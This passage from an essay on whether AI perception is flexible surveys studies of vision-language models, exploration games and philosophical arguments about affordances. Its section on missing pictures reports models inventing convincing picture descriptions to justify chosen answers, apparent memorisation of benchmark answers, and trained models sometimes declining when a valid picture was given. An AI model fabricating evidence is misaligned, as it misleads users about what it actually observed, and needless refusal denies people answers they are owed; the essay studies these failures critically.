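The tolerance for shuffling was designed into the architecture. The sum guarantees it, even in an agent trained only with inputs in a fixed order. Training added the ability to identify the inputs. This is useful for a robot with crossed wires, but much narrower than what Bach-y-Rita's volunteers did. They received a coarser signal through a different sense, whereas the agents received the same signals in a different order. The design also doesn't help if somebody rewires the motors, because it covers only inputs.

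### Answers about missing pictures

A system must detect that information is missing before it can look for it, and vision-language models often fail to do this. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested how models answer questions about a picture when they are given no picture. The models often described one anyway, with whatever details would lead to the answer they chose. These descriptions were not noticeably different from descriptions of real pictures. Just mentioning the dataset's name raised the models' accuracy, which suggests that they had learned its patterns, or some of its answers, in training.

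An answer of this kind can easily be correct. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) cites a frontier model that answered three quarters of the questions correctly without the picture. This doesn't prove that the model ignores a picture when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image, but treats the comparison only as indirect evidence, because the output alone isn't enough to tell whether the model used the image. A model may use the picture and still give the answer it would have guessed. But a benchmark is a poor test of vision if models can answer most of its questions without the pictures.

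In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 19,004 samples from ten fields and found that they gave such unsupported answers at rates of 57.3% to 75.0%. The researchers lowered the rate to 7.5% by using a separate network to check whether the picture matched the question, and withholding the answer if it didn't. This improves the system as a whole without changing the model itself.

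Models can also learn to decline to answer when the evidence is missing. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* explains that ordinary training never shows a model how to respond in that case, so it answers as if it had filled in the picture from the question. Across ten base models, additional training reduced the rate of such answers from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18%, and eliminated them for blank images. Most of the remaining errors involved pictures of the right kind but the wrong case, such as another patient's scan. The trained models also sometimes declined when the picture was valid. A person in the same position would ask for the picture, so declining is only the first step in a search for evidence.

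ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games on grids of coloured cells, is the nearest thing to a direct test of active search. The player receives no instructions and has to act to find out what the controls do and how to win. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 99.9% and used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The score measures the model together with the software that runs it, so it doesn't show what the model could do alone.

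The result is good evidence that such a system can explore to find a hidden rule. But the games involve little difficult vision, and in every one the need to explore is obvious. The vision-language models that failed with a crop tool usually failed because they never called it. They needed to recognise when a closer look was necessary, which is a different skill from exploring when there is nothing else to do.

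### Can an algorithm find a new use for an object?

James Gibson coined the word "affordance" for what the surroundings offer an animal. A log affords sitting to a person and shelter to a beetle. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that only organisms can take advantage of new affordances. If they are right, no amount of training will make an algorithm's perception fully flexible. Their argument has this form:

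1. Nobody can list in advance all the uses that an object might have.
2. An algorithm can deal only with possibilities that were fixed in advance.
3. An algorithm therefore cannot find new uses, whereas organisms do.

It is plausible that nobody could list every use of a screwdriver, because someone will always find another, such as wedging a window or testing whether a cake is done. But "fixed in advance" is ambiguous, since a system's inputs and outputs can be fixed without its uses being fixed. A digital camera's pixels fix the finite set of pictures it can produce, yet that set already includes photographs of tools that nobody has invented. Similarly, the commands that a robot arm accepts include the movements for wedging a window, whether or not anybody thought of that use.

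Layzell's evolved radio is a practical counterexample to the broad claim that an algorithm cannot exploit new uses. His algorithm chose from a fixed set of switch settings, but using the circuit board as an aerial was not on any list. Roli and colleagues could reply that the algorithm kept high-scoring circuits without identifying anything, and that people recognised the radio. They would then no longer be denying that an algorithm can exploit a new use, only that it understands the use as serving a purpose of its own.

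Jaeger (2023) develops this point in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, arguing that living things manufacture themselves and can therefore set their own goals, while algorithms cannot. This difference may be important, but it concerns agency. A robot that reliably found new tools for goals people gave it would have flexible perception in the functional sense, even if it had no goals of its own.

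In the online discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, one commenter objects to Roli and colleagues' claim that an algorithm's actions do not arise from the "historicity of internal organization". The commenter takes this phrase to mean memory and points out that language models have plenty of it in their weights and in the text they are processing. The objection seems right on that reading, but Roli and colleagues could answer that an organism's history also shaped the body that its goals depend on.

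Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a related argument, that mathematics cannot adequately model the human nervous system. Rapaport (2023) replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that they show only that this is impossible in practice with current techniques, not that it is logically impossible. Similarly, the difficulty of programming a robot to notice new uses doesn't make it impossible for a robot to learn to notice them.

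The robot evidence doesn't yet settle whether learned systems perceive flexibly. GEN-1.5 swept a block with a banana, but only after people had demonstrated the sweeping with a brush. A better test would be to give a robot a goal and a room of ordinary objects, without a demonstration, and count how often it finds a use for them that wasn't in its training data.

### One general ability or many separate ones

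The best argument for flexibility is that a single network can do so many tasks without being redesigned. Veo 3 attempted dozens of visual tasks from instructions alone. Vision-language models went from failing most of a children's puzzle test to approaching adult scores within months, at least when they could run code. People are not perfectly flexible either, since they need months of practice with a tongue display and most would play shuffled Pong very badly. A fair comparison cannot require machines to adjust instantly to changes that people could not handle.

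The narrower explanation is that each success depends on something specific, such as practice on similar pictures, an architecture that ignores order, or a program that does the tracing. If so, performance should drop sharply without that support, even on a task that looks almost the same to a person. Gemini's results on the two line tasks fit this prediction, as do the descriptions that models invented for missing pictures. Models with a general ability to see should have avoided both errors.

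The rapid improvement shows that the earlier failures were not permanent limits, but it does not show whether perception became more general or developers fixed narrow weaknesses one at a time. If perception had become more general, scores on a new test of simple vision should rise before developers could train for it. The scores below 60% on PerceptionBench are a reason to doubt that it has, but a weak one without a human score for comparison.

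None of these studies tested one system on all four requirements. The agents that tolerated shuffled inputs could not answer questions about photographs, and the models that could were not tested with rearranged sensors. The results so far fit better with a growing set of separately acquired abilities than with a single flexible one.
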